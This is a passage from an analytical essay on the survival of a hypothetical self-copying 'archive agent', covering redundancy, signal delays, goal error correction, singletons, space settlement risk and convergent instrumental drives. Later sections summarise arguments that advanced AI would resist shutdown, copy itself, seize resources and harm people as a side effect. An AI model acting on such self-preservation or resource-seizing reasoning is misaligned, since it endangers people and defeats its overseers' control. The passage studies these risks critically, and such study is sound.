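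Ecologists have found a similar pattern in the extinction of animal populations. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews models in which the average time to extinction grows exponentially with population size, as long as individuals die independently. When strong, rapid changes in the environment affect all individuals together, the average time grows only as a power of population size. If bad conditions last long enough, a larger population is no safer than a small one. These populations are more fragile than the archive agent, because animals can't restore their whole population from one survivor by the next year. But the models show that the limited protection from large numbers doesn't depend on one convenient choice of hazard.

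### How fast copies can multiply

Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that the number of an agent's copies can grow at most with the cube of time. Nothing the agent sends out can travel faster than light, so after time t all of its copies lie within a sphere of radius ct, where c is now the speed of light. Every copy takes some mass and energy, and the volume of the sphere that can supply them grows as t³.

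That limit allows much faster growth than the logarithmic rate needed, and it also allows growth with the square of time, which a varying shared hazard might require. It rules out doubling every period forever, so an agent whose risks were so closely linked that it required exponential growth would eventually have too few copies.

The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits the number of copies, because the agent will eventually be unable to reach more galaxies and will run out of new material. Once the number of copies stops growing, the chance of lasting forever is zero on this model. This limit hardly matters in practice, since a hundred independent vaults, each with a hazard of 10 percent per century, would last 10¹⁰⁰ centuries on average. Sandberg and Armstrong are more concerned that matter may one day become too unstable to store information, which would be a common-mode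 risk to every copy.

They still conclude that "a drastic reduction in long-term risk does not necessarily require enormous resources". The calculation supports this for independent hazards. For shared hazards, it shows only that making more copies is the wrong remedy. The amount of matter a better remedy would need depends on the hazard.

### Being many or being smart

Eubanks distinguishes two ways to survive. One is to exist as many varied copies that live in different ways and places, as life on Earth does. Copies don't help when only the original matters, as in his example of an oil painting. The other way is to be smart, and he argues that a single subject that cannot copy itself has to rely on this.

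He compares the two in what he calls the Survival Game. On each turn the environment plays a one, a zero or a blank, and the subject chooses its move without seeing the environment's. If the subject takes part, it gains a year of life on a one and dies on a zero. It can also pass, which is always safe but gains it nothing, or self-destruct. The subject wins if its lifespan grows without limit.

A fire takes part on every turn, so it dies the first time the environment plays a zero. A smarter subject can survive without predicting every turn. For example, if the environment plays a one on every even or prime turn and a zero on the rest, a subject that takes part only on even turns lives forever, even if it can't identify primes.

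The two strategies handle surprises in the environment differently. Suppose the environment seems to play a one on every odd turn, but actually plays a zero on turn 999 and on every odd multiple of 999 after that. Among many varied copies, some will happen to pass on turn 999. They survive and multiply until the next disaster on turn 2,997. A single subject has to work out the exception before turn 999. Eubanks concludes that it must spend most of its effort on observation, experiment and theory, and keep getting better at them for as long as it wants to live. He thinks both strategies can work, but that having many copies is more robust.

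A thousand identical copies would all take part on turn 999 and die together. Eubanks's first strategy therefore works only if the copies behave differently, in which case they may no longer be one agent.

In the model, growing without copying itself helps an agent survive only if the added size makes it better at foreseeing or withstanding danger, as a larger computer might. To match six independent vaults that each face a 10 percent hazard per century, the agent must reduce the hazard to its one body to 1 in a million per century. To have a chance of lasting forever, it must keep reducing that hazard. Eubanks gives a formula for a risk that falls fast enough. If the chance of surviving the first year is p, and later years have chances p^b, p^(b²) and so on, with b less than 1, then the chance of lasting forever is p^(1/(1−b)). For b = 0.6, this equals the chance of surviving 2.5 years at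 the first year's risk.

An agent could also destroy itself. If it lasts long enough, it will have to replace its parts and rewrite its own rules, and Eubanks asks how it could be sure never to drop the rule against self-destruction. He compares this with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no single method can do this for every program. Eubanks then multiplies any single system's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts.

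The comparison is fair as a warning, but the factor isn't justified. Nobody would build a long-lived agent by choosing a program at random, and, as Eubanks himself notes, engineers can sometimes prove a particular program is safe even though no method works for every program. The problem isn't confined to single systems either, since the archive agent could send the same faulty rule change to all its vaults.

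### What this means for the archive agent

The archive agent can protect itself by making many copies, because any correct copy satisfies it. With enough material for ten vaults, it could instead build one vault ten times as massive. A generous assumption is that the massive vault would be ten times safer, with a 1 percent chance of being lost per century instead of 10 percent. If the ten small vaults fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in a given century is one in ten billion. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of an event that destroys all ten together, they are about a hundred times safer than the massive vault.

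Separation between copies matters more than mass, and how far apart they need to be depends on which hazards they still share. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a colony at a nearby star removes the risk of extinction from interplanetary war or from a catastrophe at the home star.

Survival alone gives the agent reason to build a handful of vaults quickly, place them far apart, run them on different software and check them often. After that it needs only slow growth. An agent with no other use for matter might still want more copies, since each one lowers its risk slightly. The tenth independent vault lowers the risk per century by less than one in a billion, while a shared hazard of 1 in 10,000 is more than a hundred thousand times larger than that. Even if a varying shared hazard meant the agent needed t² vaults after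 t centuries, it would have a trillion after a million centuries. At a thousand tons each, they would contain less than a millionth of the Earth's mass.

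## Size, distance and whether the agent stays one agent

A vault on Mars would survive an asteroid that destroyed every vault on Earth, but a message from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach it. Distance protects the archive agent's copies but slows any decision they make together. If the agent grows in one place instead, it runs into problems with heat, weight and wiring.

### How long a signal takes

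Light, the fastest possible signal, covers about 300,000 km per second. Sandberg measures how much delay matters to a computer or a mind with the ratio

$$S=\frac{L}{v\,t},$$

where L is the width of the system, v is the speed of its signals and t is the time one part needs for one step. A human brain has an S of about 1, because a nerve signal crosses it in roughly the time a neuron takes to fire. The Internet has an S of about 3. When S is very large, each part takes many steps alone before it can learn what the others are doing.

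The table gives the time light takes to cross four distances. The last column shows how long each crossing would seem to a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person.

| Distance | Time for one crossing | Questions and answers that fit in | One crossing to a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's diameter | 42 milliseconds | 12 per second | 12 hours |
| Jupiter's diameter | 0.47 seconds | 1 per second | 5.4 days |
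| Diameter of Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 43 per day | 32 years |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | 12 per century | 4.2 million years |

Sandberg calculates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could be at most 30,000 km wide before signal delays began to limit it. A mind as wide as the Earth could hold an ordinary conversation, but one as wide as Jupiter would have to think at about a fifth of human speed. A mind spread across the Earth's orbit could agree on a plan for next week, but not on how to dodge a missile arriving in ten minutes. A mind split between two neighboring stars could still agree on plans for the next thousand years, but an emergency at one star would be over before the part at the other star knew about it.

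A very large mind might cope by delegating, as Sandberg points out human brains already do. Fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones step in when needed. People still feel like one mind, even though they become conscious of some of their actions several hundred milliseconds late. Sandberg conjectures that a larger mind could have many more levels, with the highest ones very slow. He adds in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, that such a civilization as a whole might find the universe moving at a convenient speed while its individual members found it frozen.

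Delegation helps only with decisions that the top level can safely leave to others. If the Mars vault has one minute to decide whether to fire on an approaching ship, the agent as a whole cannot make that decision and can at best give the vault a good rule in advance.

### Heat, weight and wiring

An agent could keep its delays short by packing everything into one body. The body would produce heat throughout its volume but, without pumped coolant, could lose it only through its surface. For a sphere of radius R that produces P watts per cubic meter and has a surface temperature T, the two balance when

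$$\tfrac{4}{3}\pi R^3P=4\pi R^2\sigma T^4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{3\sigma T^4}{P},$$

where σ is a physical constant. Sandberg's post takes 3,600 K as the temperature at which ordinary matter melts. At 100 watts per cubic centimeter, which is somewhat more than current processors produce, the largest possible radius is 29 cm. At the heat output of a human brain it is 2 km.

Computers can be much larger if they run slowly. One type of circuit in the post has a size limit of 470 meters at full speed and 470 km at 3 percent of full speed. Pumped coolant also helps, but the pipes take up space and so lengthen the delays. Sandberg concludes that asteroid-sized computers are far easier to build than Jupiter-sized ones. He expects any planet-sized computer either to store data most of the time or to use reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information. Heat would limit the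 archive agent less than an agent that wanted to think as much as possible, because the archive agent mainly stores data.

Gravity sets another limit. The pressure at the center of a solid ball with density ρ and radius R is

$$p=\frac{2\pi G\rho^2R^2}{3},$$

where G is the gravitational constant. Sandberg estimates that the bonds in diamond fail at about 1.64 × 10¹¹ pascals, which limits a diamond ball to a radius of about 9,760 km. Halving the density doubles this radius, so a structure of the same strength could be as wide as Jupiter if its average density were about half that of water. Sandberg also describes ways to support more weight, such as spinning the structure, charging its parts so that they repel one another, or holding it up with circulating streams of magnetic pellets. He sees no physical limit to the size of a well-balanced system. But a body that collapses when its supports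 lose power has a hazard that a smaller body doesn't.

Sandberg's Zeus has a radius of 9,000 km, close to the limit for diamond. Its processing units, or nodes, are 0.3 mm wide, the distance light travels in the picosecond (a trillionth of a second) that a node needs for one step. Each node has about 100 links to other nodes, but only about one runs to a distant part of the sphere.

Even so, the long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. All the processors and memory would fit in an outer layer 1,350 meters thick, with links filling the interior, so more than 99.9 percent of the volume would be wiring. The wiring dominates because the number of nodes grows with the cube of the radius, while the average length of a long link grows with the radius itself. The total volume of the links therefore grows as R⁴. If Zeus were twice as wide, with the same density of nodes, it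 would have eight times as many nodes but would need sixteen times as much wiring. (Sandberg's figure of 5 × 10³⁷ nodes seems to be a slip, since only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes of the stated size would fit in the layer. The ratio of links to nodes doesn't depend on it.)

Zeus would run at 4 K, one degree above the temperature of the surrounding universe, and would give off only about 10 billion watts, roughly the output of ten large power stations. A signal from its center would take 0.03 seconds to reach the surface. In that time a node could take 30 billion steps, so even this compact design would consist of many small parts that mostly operate independently.

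### Shells around a star

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, called solid planet-sized brains obsolete. He argued that one the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He was right about the melting, since a Jupiter-sized ball that gave off the Sun's whole output would have a surface temperature of about 18,000 K, three times the Sun's.

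In Bradbury's alternative, the Matrioshka brain, each shell of computers runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. He estimates that it would use about 10²⁶ watts, the star's entire output, and all the useful building material in a solar system. In *Matrioshka Brain*, a short paper in a student journal, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) calculated that the design would have 9 × 10¹⁸ times the computing power of the fastest supercomputer at the time. They also found that it would need more resources than anyone can currently supply.

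Shells solve the heat problem by adding distance, because a larger shell is colder and erasing a bit takes less energy at low temperatures. Sandberg calculates that the shell around the Sun that could erase the most bits per second would have a radius of 629 light-hours, so a signal from the center would take 26 days to reach it. He regards this shell as far too large to be practical. His Uranos swarm would orbit at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with an average delay of 11 minutes between distant parts.

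Bradbury describes Matrioshka brains as "essentially immortal". Such a structure could lose many of its parts and rebuild them, but all its shells depend on one star, and signals to a second site at another star would take years.

### One wide mind or several compact ones

Bradbury argued in 2002 that a long-lived intelligence has to be spread out in space, and added in parentheses that this may mean a tradeoff between longevity and intelligence. He did not explain why, but signal delay is the likely reason. Spreading out can let an agent survive a local disaster that would end a compact one. But signals then take longer to travel between its parts, so it can't think as quickly as one mind, and the parts must often act without consulting one another.

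This tradeoff is severe for an agent that spreads one mind over a wide area, but an agent can instead put a complete, compact mind at each site. The archive agent already does this by keeping a copy of its software in every vault. Each copy thinks as fast as its own hardware allows, and losing one doesn't damage the others. The agent gives up any extra intelligence it could have gained by pooling its hardware, but guarding files may not require much intelligence. However, the copies are separate decision-makers, and their goals might diverge.

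### Value drift and error correction

Value drift is gradual change in the goals of an agent or of its parts. For example, radiation might flip bits in the file that stores a vault's goals, or a vault might accidentally change its goals while rewriting its software to solve a local problem. If even one vault in a thousand came to value building new vaults more than guarding the archive, its descendants might eventually outnumber all the others. The agent's copies at the nearest star would not learn of the change for at least 4.2 years, and their reply would take another 4.2 years to arrive.

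Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reply to this worry in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, could store its goals digitally and use error correction to make mistakes in the record extremely unlikely, even over millions or billions of years.

Majority voting is a simple form of error correction. Suppose the archive and the agent's goals together fill one petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day, about the error rate of ordinary computer memory. A bit stored in a single copy then has a 0.4 percent chance of going a billion years without flipping.

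Now let the agent store every bit five times and reset all five once a day to whatever value the majority has. An error becomes permanent only if at least three of the five flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

$$10\times(1.5\times10^{-11})^3\approx3.4\times10^{-32}.$$

Over a billion years, the expected number of permanent errors across all 8 × 10¹⁵ bits is about 0.0001, so the file has a 99.99 percent chance of being perfect at the end. With three copies of each bit instead of five, the expected number would be about two million.

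To protect against fires and earthquakes as well, the agent could keep the fivefold file at five sites. This would take 25 petabytes in total, which fits on about a thousand large hard drives. Storing goals reliably takes almost no matter compared with a planet, so the agent would have little reason to convert one just to guard against copying errors.

Distance makes the voting less effective. Suppose the agent kept only one copy at each of five stars, and each vote took 8.5 years, enough time for a message to go to a neighboring star and back. More bits would flip between votes, and the expected number of permanent errors would rise to nearly a thousand. The agent can avoid this by keeping five copies at every star and voting locally.

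The calculation assumes that bits flip independently and that working machines supply power and replace old hardware for a billion years. Voting would not detect a software fault that changed all five copies in the same way. It also does not stop a vault from changing its goals on purpose, though an agent that wants to achieve its present goals usually has a reason not to.

Even perfect copies of a goal can lead to different actions. Suppose that after a million years only a few machines can still read the archive's original file format, and they are wearing out. One vault translates the archive into a new format and erases the old version, because it does not count unreadable data as an archive. A vault at another star counts the erasure as the destruction of the archive, which it exists to prevent. Their goal files are identical, but whoever wrote the goal never decided whether a translation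 counts as a correct copy.

The agent could make the vaults more consistent by storing a working copy of its original mind and restarting it to rule on such cases. But the original mind would know only what each vault told it, so two vaults with different information could get different rulings. The vaults would need at least eight years to exchange a question and an answer, and by then one might already have erased its old disks.

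### When copies count as one agent

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it may be better to distinguish software agents by their final goals than by their bodies, memories or personalities. If agents can swap memories and skills freely, keeping the same goal may be a key part of survival for them. By that standard, the archive agent survives as long as some vault still pursues its goal, and all the vaults with that goal might count as one agent.

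How well this works depends on the content of the goal. Each vault's goal is for at least one correct copy of the archive to exist somewhere, so a vault would let itself be destroyed if that made the archive safer. If the goal were instead "keep my own vault running", exact copies of it would give a thousand vaults a thousand different goals, because "my own" refers to a different vault each time. Two vaults could then fight over the last working generator even if neither goal file contained an error.

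A shared goal isn't enough by itself to keep the vaults one agent. Two vaults that share a goal but sabotage each other over a file format aren't choosing their actions as one system. The vaults also need a way to settle disagreements or keep them harmless, such as an advance agreement that no vault may ever erase another's disks. Identical software would help too, because each vault could work out what the others would probably decide from the information it knew they had.

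Whether the agent stays one agent also affects who controls the future. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel counts values as locked in when an artificial general intelligence singleton holds them and they do not change over time. A thousand vaults with identical, unchanging goals might not meet this definition if they can't act as a single decision-maker.

A vault that broke away from the archive agent would be an unusually dangerous rival, because it would know where the other vaults were and what software they ran. The agent could reduce this danger by making distant vaults very simple, able to store, check and copy files but not to reconsider what the files are for. They would then have less to disagree about, but they would also be worse at handling unforeseen hazards.

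## Whether one expanding agent would lower the risk to everyone

One very powerful agent might make everybody safer, because some of the worst dangers people face come from having many independent powers in the world. An agent strong enough to stop wars would protect not only the archive, as a vault inside an asteroid would, but also the people those wars would have killed.

### What a singleton could prevent

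Bostrom argues that any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races between states that fear each other. It could ban a new weapon on both sides and check that they comply. He thinks it could also prevent a race to settle space, which, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, would burn up resources that everyone might otherwise have shared.

A singleton might matter most if some future invention makes mass destruction easy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

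In his main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. If glass and a battery had been enough, governments could not have kept the secret for long, and they would have had to try to confiscate the world's glass and batteries.

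Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom also mentions a version in which the result is an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

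Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in 100 million wanted to use such a weapon, about 80 of the world's 8 billion people would want to. Even if the police had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, they would have only a 45 percent chance of stopping all 80. Bostrom concludes that a general defense would require far more preventive policing and global governance than exists today, and a singleton could supply both.

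This argument supports control rather than matter conversion. A singleton needs enough machinery to monitor dangerous work and defeat any rival, which might take only a tiny part of a planet's matter. But it may have to spread into space, because by Bostrom's definition a world government is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach of the Earth. To remain one, a singleton must therefore forbid space settlement, travel with the settlers or arrive before them.

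The archive agent would stop a nuclear war if the war threatened its vaults, but it would have no reason to intervene if it could protect them with less effort by digging them deeper.

### More worlds, more chances of disaster

Settling other worlds protects a civilization against local disasters, but every new settlement is another place where someone could start a disaster that reaches all of them. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists possible galaxy-wide disasters, including vacuum decay, hostile self-replicating probes and a malicious superintelligence. He argues that even if such a disaster is very unlikely to start in any given star system, one will almost certainly start somewhere, given enough systems and time.

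The philosopher Toby Ord replied that he already knew extra settlements do not help against dangers that reach all of them, but he had not noticed that they increase the risk from dangers nobody can defend against. A civilization with 100 billion settled systems would face as much of that risk in one century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries.

Suppose each system has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting an unstoppable disaster. Across 100 billion systems, the chance that at least one does so is

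$$1-(1-10^{-12})^{10^{11}}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%$$

per century. At that rate the civilization has an even chance of being gone within about 700 years. To reduce the total to 1 percent per century, each system would have to bring its own risk down to one in ten trillion.

Ord also gave a toy model with made-up numbers. Each of N planets has a probability µ per century of being destroyed alone, and a probability p of starting something that destroys them all. The survivors resettle any lost planets before the next century. While the probabilities are small, the hazard to the whole civilization is about

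$$\mu^N+Np.$$

The table takes µ as 0.1 and p as one in a million. It gives each hazard as chances in a million per century.

| Planets | Every planet lost separately | One planet destroys all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,001 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2 | 10,002 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | about 632,000 | about 632,000 |

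Expansion makes the civilization much safer up to six planets, and then slowly makes it less safe. With more than about 105,000 planets, it is in greater danger than it was with one.

Adding one more planet to N planets removes a hazard of (1 − µ)µ^N and adds a hazard of p, so it helps only while (1 − µ)µ^N is larger than p. If p were a million times smaller, the safest number of planets would rise only from six to twelve. The exact figures are not meaningful, but the safest number stays small because each extra planet gives a tenth as much protection as the one before and adds the same amount of danger.

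A civilization that keeps growing can still have a chance of lasting forever if p, the risk per system, falls quickly enough. In a sphere expanding at a steady speed, the number of settled systems grows with the cube of time, so the total risk over all time is finite only if p falls faster than 1/t⁴.

### Replies to Stone

Stone's conclusion requires each system to have some chance of starting a galaxy-wide disaster. One commenter objected that he treats the systems as more independent than they are. If physics allows no such disaster, no number of systems or centuries will produce one. If there is a 40 percent chance that such disasters are possible at all, the chance that one ever happens cannot exceed 40 percent. In 2025 Stone thought it extremely likely that at least one danger on his list was real and could end a galactic civilization. Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*,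 gives a probability of 20 to 70 percent, depending on the day.

Other critics doubted that an attacker could destroy a whole galaxy. A laser that can destroy something light-years away must focus its energy on a very small spot, and the target can keep moving unpredictably. An attacker ten light-years away sees the target where it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a critic added that outside attackers could have no meaningful technological advantage, because all mature civilizations would know the same physics. Stone believed in 2025 that attackers would eventually win any such contest, but by 2026 he leaned toward defenders. These defensive advantages do not protect against vacuum decay.

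Several replies proposed central control, such as sending AI monitors with every group of settlers to enforce the law. Stone agreed that later, faster ships could probably catch up with early settlers and bring them under a common government, although the settlers might resist.

An agent expanding from Earth could not prevent a disaster that aliens had already started elsewhere. Humanity's existence in a universe 13.8 billion years old is only weak evidence against such a disaster, though one commenter took comfort from it. If the disaster were spreading at the speed of light, anyone it had not yet reached would see no sign of it.

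### Torres, Ćirković and Deudney on space settlement

The dispute over whether settlement makes people safer is older than Stone's essay. In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argued that settlers on distant worlds would grow apart in their biology, culture and politics. Because no government could keep the peace over such distances, each world would have reason to fear the others and perhaps to strike first.

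The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that this picture of a war of all against all was largely unpersuasive. He thought the greater danger was that people would take it too seriously and delay or prevent space settlement.

Torres's point about distance also applies to attackers, because slow travel hinders an invading fleet as much as a police force. Ćirković is right that people can't stay on the Earth forever, but natural risks are low enough that waiting a few centuries would add little danger. People could use that time to decide how to govern distant settlements.

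The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further in *Dark Skies* (2020), arguing that large-scale expansion into space would increase the risk of catastrophe and that people should give it up for the foreseeable future. His examples include ballistic missiles, which travel through space and have made nuclear war more dangerous, and the possible misuse of asteroid deflection. Stone recalls Deudney arguing that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, because it would develop its own culture and escape Earth's control.

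These arguments are strongest against expansion by many independent groups. If one agent ran every settlement and could stay united over such distances, the settlements would not go to war with each other.

### How far one controller would help

A single controller removes some of the danger from a large civilization but not all of it. To see how much, suppose there are N sites, and K of them have equipment that could start an unstoppable disaster. Each of those K sites has a probability b per century of doing so by accident. There are also M independent decision-makers, each with a probability a of starting a disaster by choice. The total hazard is then roughly

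$$\mu^N+Kb+Ma.$$

A singleton reduces M to one. It does not reduce K unless it also keeps dangerous equipment away from most sites.

Suppose 100 billion systems each have the equipment, and nine-tenths of the earlier one-in-a-trillion risk comes from choice and one-tenth from accidents. If each system has its own government, the total risk is again about 9.5 percent per century. Under one controller it falls to about 1 percent, almost all of it from accidents, which gives the civilization an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years. If the controller allows the equipment in only 1,000 systems, the risk from accidents falls to one in ten billion per century.

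Ord suggested several ways to achieve this. Some settlements could have no people and only harvest energy, while others could be comfortable but use simple technology. People could also live in virtual worlds and be unable to affect anything outside them. The archive agent's simplest vaults would be safe for the same reason. An agent that built a powerful laboratory at every star would increase the risk to itself and to everyone else.

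Since warnings take years to travel between stars, the controller would need an enforcer in every system, and each enforcer would have to stay loyal as long as the civilization lasted. If all the enforcers run the same software, they may count as one decision-maker even when they cannot communicate, because in the same circumstances they would all make the same choice about whether to start a disaster.

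Stone's sequel takes a similar approach, arguing that galaxy-wide disasters become inevitable when the actors in space are powerful, numerous and free to develop different goals, and that changing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger. For example, a central enforcer could limit how many stars each civilization may own. Only the enforcer would then have the resources to start the disasters that need the most energy, and Stone worries that it might become corrupt, change its goals or start one itself. Civilizations could instead police one another, but this fails if a few of them combine their resources. He does not say which plan he prefers.

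### Whether the controller would pay for safety

A controller with the power to reduce risk must also want to do it. Economists have studied when a society would choose to pay for safety. In a first model, Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, made the hazard rate proportional to

$$C^{\epsilon}H^{-\beta},$$

where C is total consumption and H is total spending on safety. He uses totals because, for example, the risk that an engineered germ escapes depends on how much dangerous biotechnology there is, not on how much there is per person. If a civilization doubles both C and H, it multiplies its risk by 2^(ε−β). When ε is larger than β, a larger civilization is less safe even though it spends the same share of its income on safety. If ε is much larger and research brings quickly diminishing returns, catastrophe becomes unavoidable.

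Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a simpler model under the same title. The technology level A sets the most that people could consume, and a planner decides what share x of it they actually consume. They give up the rest to reduce risk, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying to detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},$$

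where α is above zero and β is larger than both α and 1. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, but the planner can lower it again by reducing x.

A planner in a poor society lets people consume everything, because extra consumption greatly improves their lives and their future is worth comparatively little. The hazard therefore rises with technology. Once people are rich, extra consumption hardly improves their lives, while extinction would deprive them of a much better future. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and under some conditions the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

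In the model, a number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving in the long run. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain. In one simulation, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2 percent a year and the risk today is 0.1 percent a year. The risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run.

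These results assume that the planner chooses the best policy by its own standards, though it may care far more about the present than the future. A singleton could carry out such a policy more easily than 200 governments. But the planner's choice changes completely if it places no value on human survival. Once the planner is giving up some consumption for safety, its best choice of x satisfies

$$A^{1-\gamma}x^{-\gamma}=\bar\delta\beta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta-1}v,$$

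where v is the value that the planner places on civilization's future. The left side is the benefit of a little more consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the danger it adds. If v is zero, there is no loss to set against the benefit, so the planner keeps x at 1 and never spends anything on safety. The hazard then rises with technology forever. In the simulation it would grow by 2 percent a year from today's 0.1 percent, and there would be an even chance of catastrophe within about 135 years.

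The archive agent would be somewhat more careful, because it wants the archive to survive. It would use resources to reduce any hazard to its vaults, and people would benefit when the same measure happened to protect them. For example, deflecting an asteroid would protect both, but sealing a vault against an engineered disease would not help the people outside. As the agent became richer and less dependent on people, the risk to the agent could fall while the risk to people continued to rise.

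### One controller is one point of failure

Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that one might turn out badly. In a world of many states, a government that ruins its economy may lose people to its neighbors or be overtaken by them. Its citizens can also see better-run societies and demand reform, and other states may intervene. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

Bostrom thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. Digital storage and error correction would protect an agent's goals from accidental change, whether those goals were good or bad. If a singleton locked in goals that left no room for most of what people value, the result would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that his 2019 model does not cover an irreversible spread of global authoritarianism.

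A simple comparison shows how much depends on the controller's goals. Let q be the probability that the singleton locks in bad goals. Let s be the probability of some other existential catastrophe if it does not, and m the probability of an existential catastrophe with no singleton. The singleton lowers the total risk only if

$$q+(1-q)s<m.$$

If m is 30 percent and s is 2 percent, q must be below about 29 percent for one expanding agent to lower the risk. People might accept those odds from a carefully designed world government. They should not accept the archive agent, because its goals give people no weight and q is therefore close to 1.

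If the hazard without a singleton stayed constant over an unlimited future, m would equal 1, and almost any singleton would seem worth the gamble. But a world of many powers might reduce its risk through treaties and better defenses, and it could still create a singleton later if these failed. People might not be able to remove a singleton once they had created one. Trying to create one could also be dangerous, especially, as Bostrom notes, if one group used force while others could still resist.

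Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep many different societies so that people could compare them and learn from mistakes. But if those societies were completely independent, any of them might build the technology that the singleton was supposed to prevent. The singleton would have to leave them free to criticize and change its policies while keeping all of them away from a few kinds of equipment.

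## Why resource acquisition by an optimizing agent endangers others

An agent whose goals give people no weight could kill them without wishing them harm, simply because it has another use for the things they live on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recall an early example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. He suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about how the prime numbers are spread out, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof faster.

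### From a chess robot to atoms

Stephen Omohundro turned this kind of example into a general argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several "drives" of advanced AI systems, which are tendencies that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro's main example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he points out that the robot wins no more games once somebody switches it off, so it ranks that outcome very low and tries to prevent it. It also tries to get more space, time, matter and usable energy because these would help it play better, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts. Omohundro expects it to break into other computers, copy itself and steal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that if the robot expects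 its maker to keep trying to unplug it, it will want to stop the maker permanently.

Omohundro also argues that advanced systems will tend to become optimizing agents even if nobody designs them that way. Suppose a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, using fuel without being better off by its own standards. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove faults like this.

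Ordinary chess programs don't defend themselves or steal computers. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. If a program considers only legal chess moves, it can't plan to stop someone from unplugging it, because that is not a chess move. The objection is right about such programs, but Omohundro's argument applies only to agents that understand the wider world, including the machines they run on, and can act there.

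Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, wrote that an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, could potentially rearrange the whole solar system unopposed. This would be fatal to people unless the AI took them into account when choosing what to build. It would not have to hate them, he wrote, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

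An optimizing agent is much more likely to want the land, water and sunlight that people depend on than the matter in their bodies. All the people on Earth together weigh around 400 million tons, less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's mass, so an agent that wanted matter would gain almost nothing from them. The famous line that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else can therefore be misleading if taken too literally. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argue more plausibly in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that people need scarce resources to survive and AIs may have other uses for those resources.

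In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI systems built with current methods. Minsky's machine has the goal its makers gave it, but nobody writes the goals of a modern AI system by hand, because developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made this way would have strange preferences that nobody chose, and that hardly any such preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of living, free people. They expect people to die mostly as a side effect, such as when the AI's factories and power plants make the planet too hot to live on. The AI might also kill people deliberately because they could build a rival AI.

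### The premises of the argument

The danger argument can be written as five premises:

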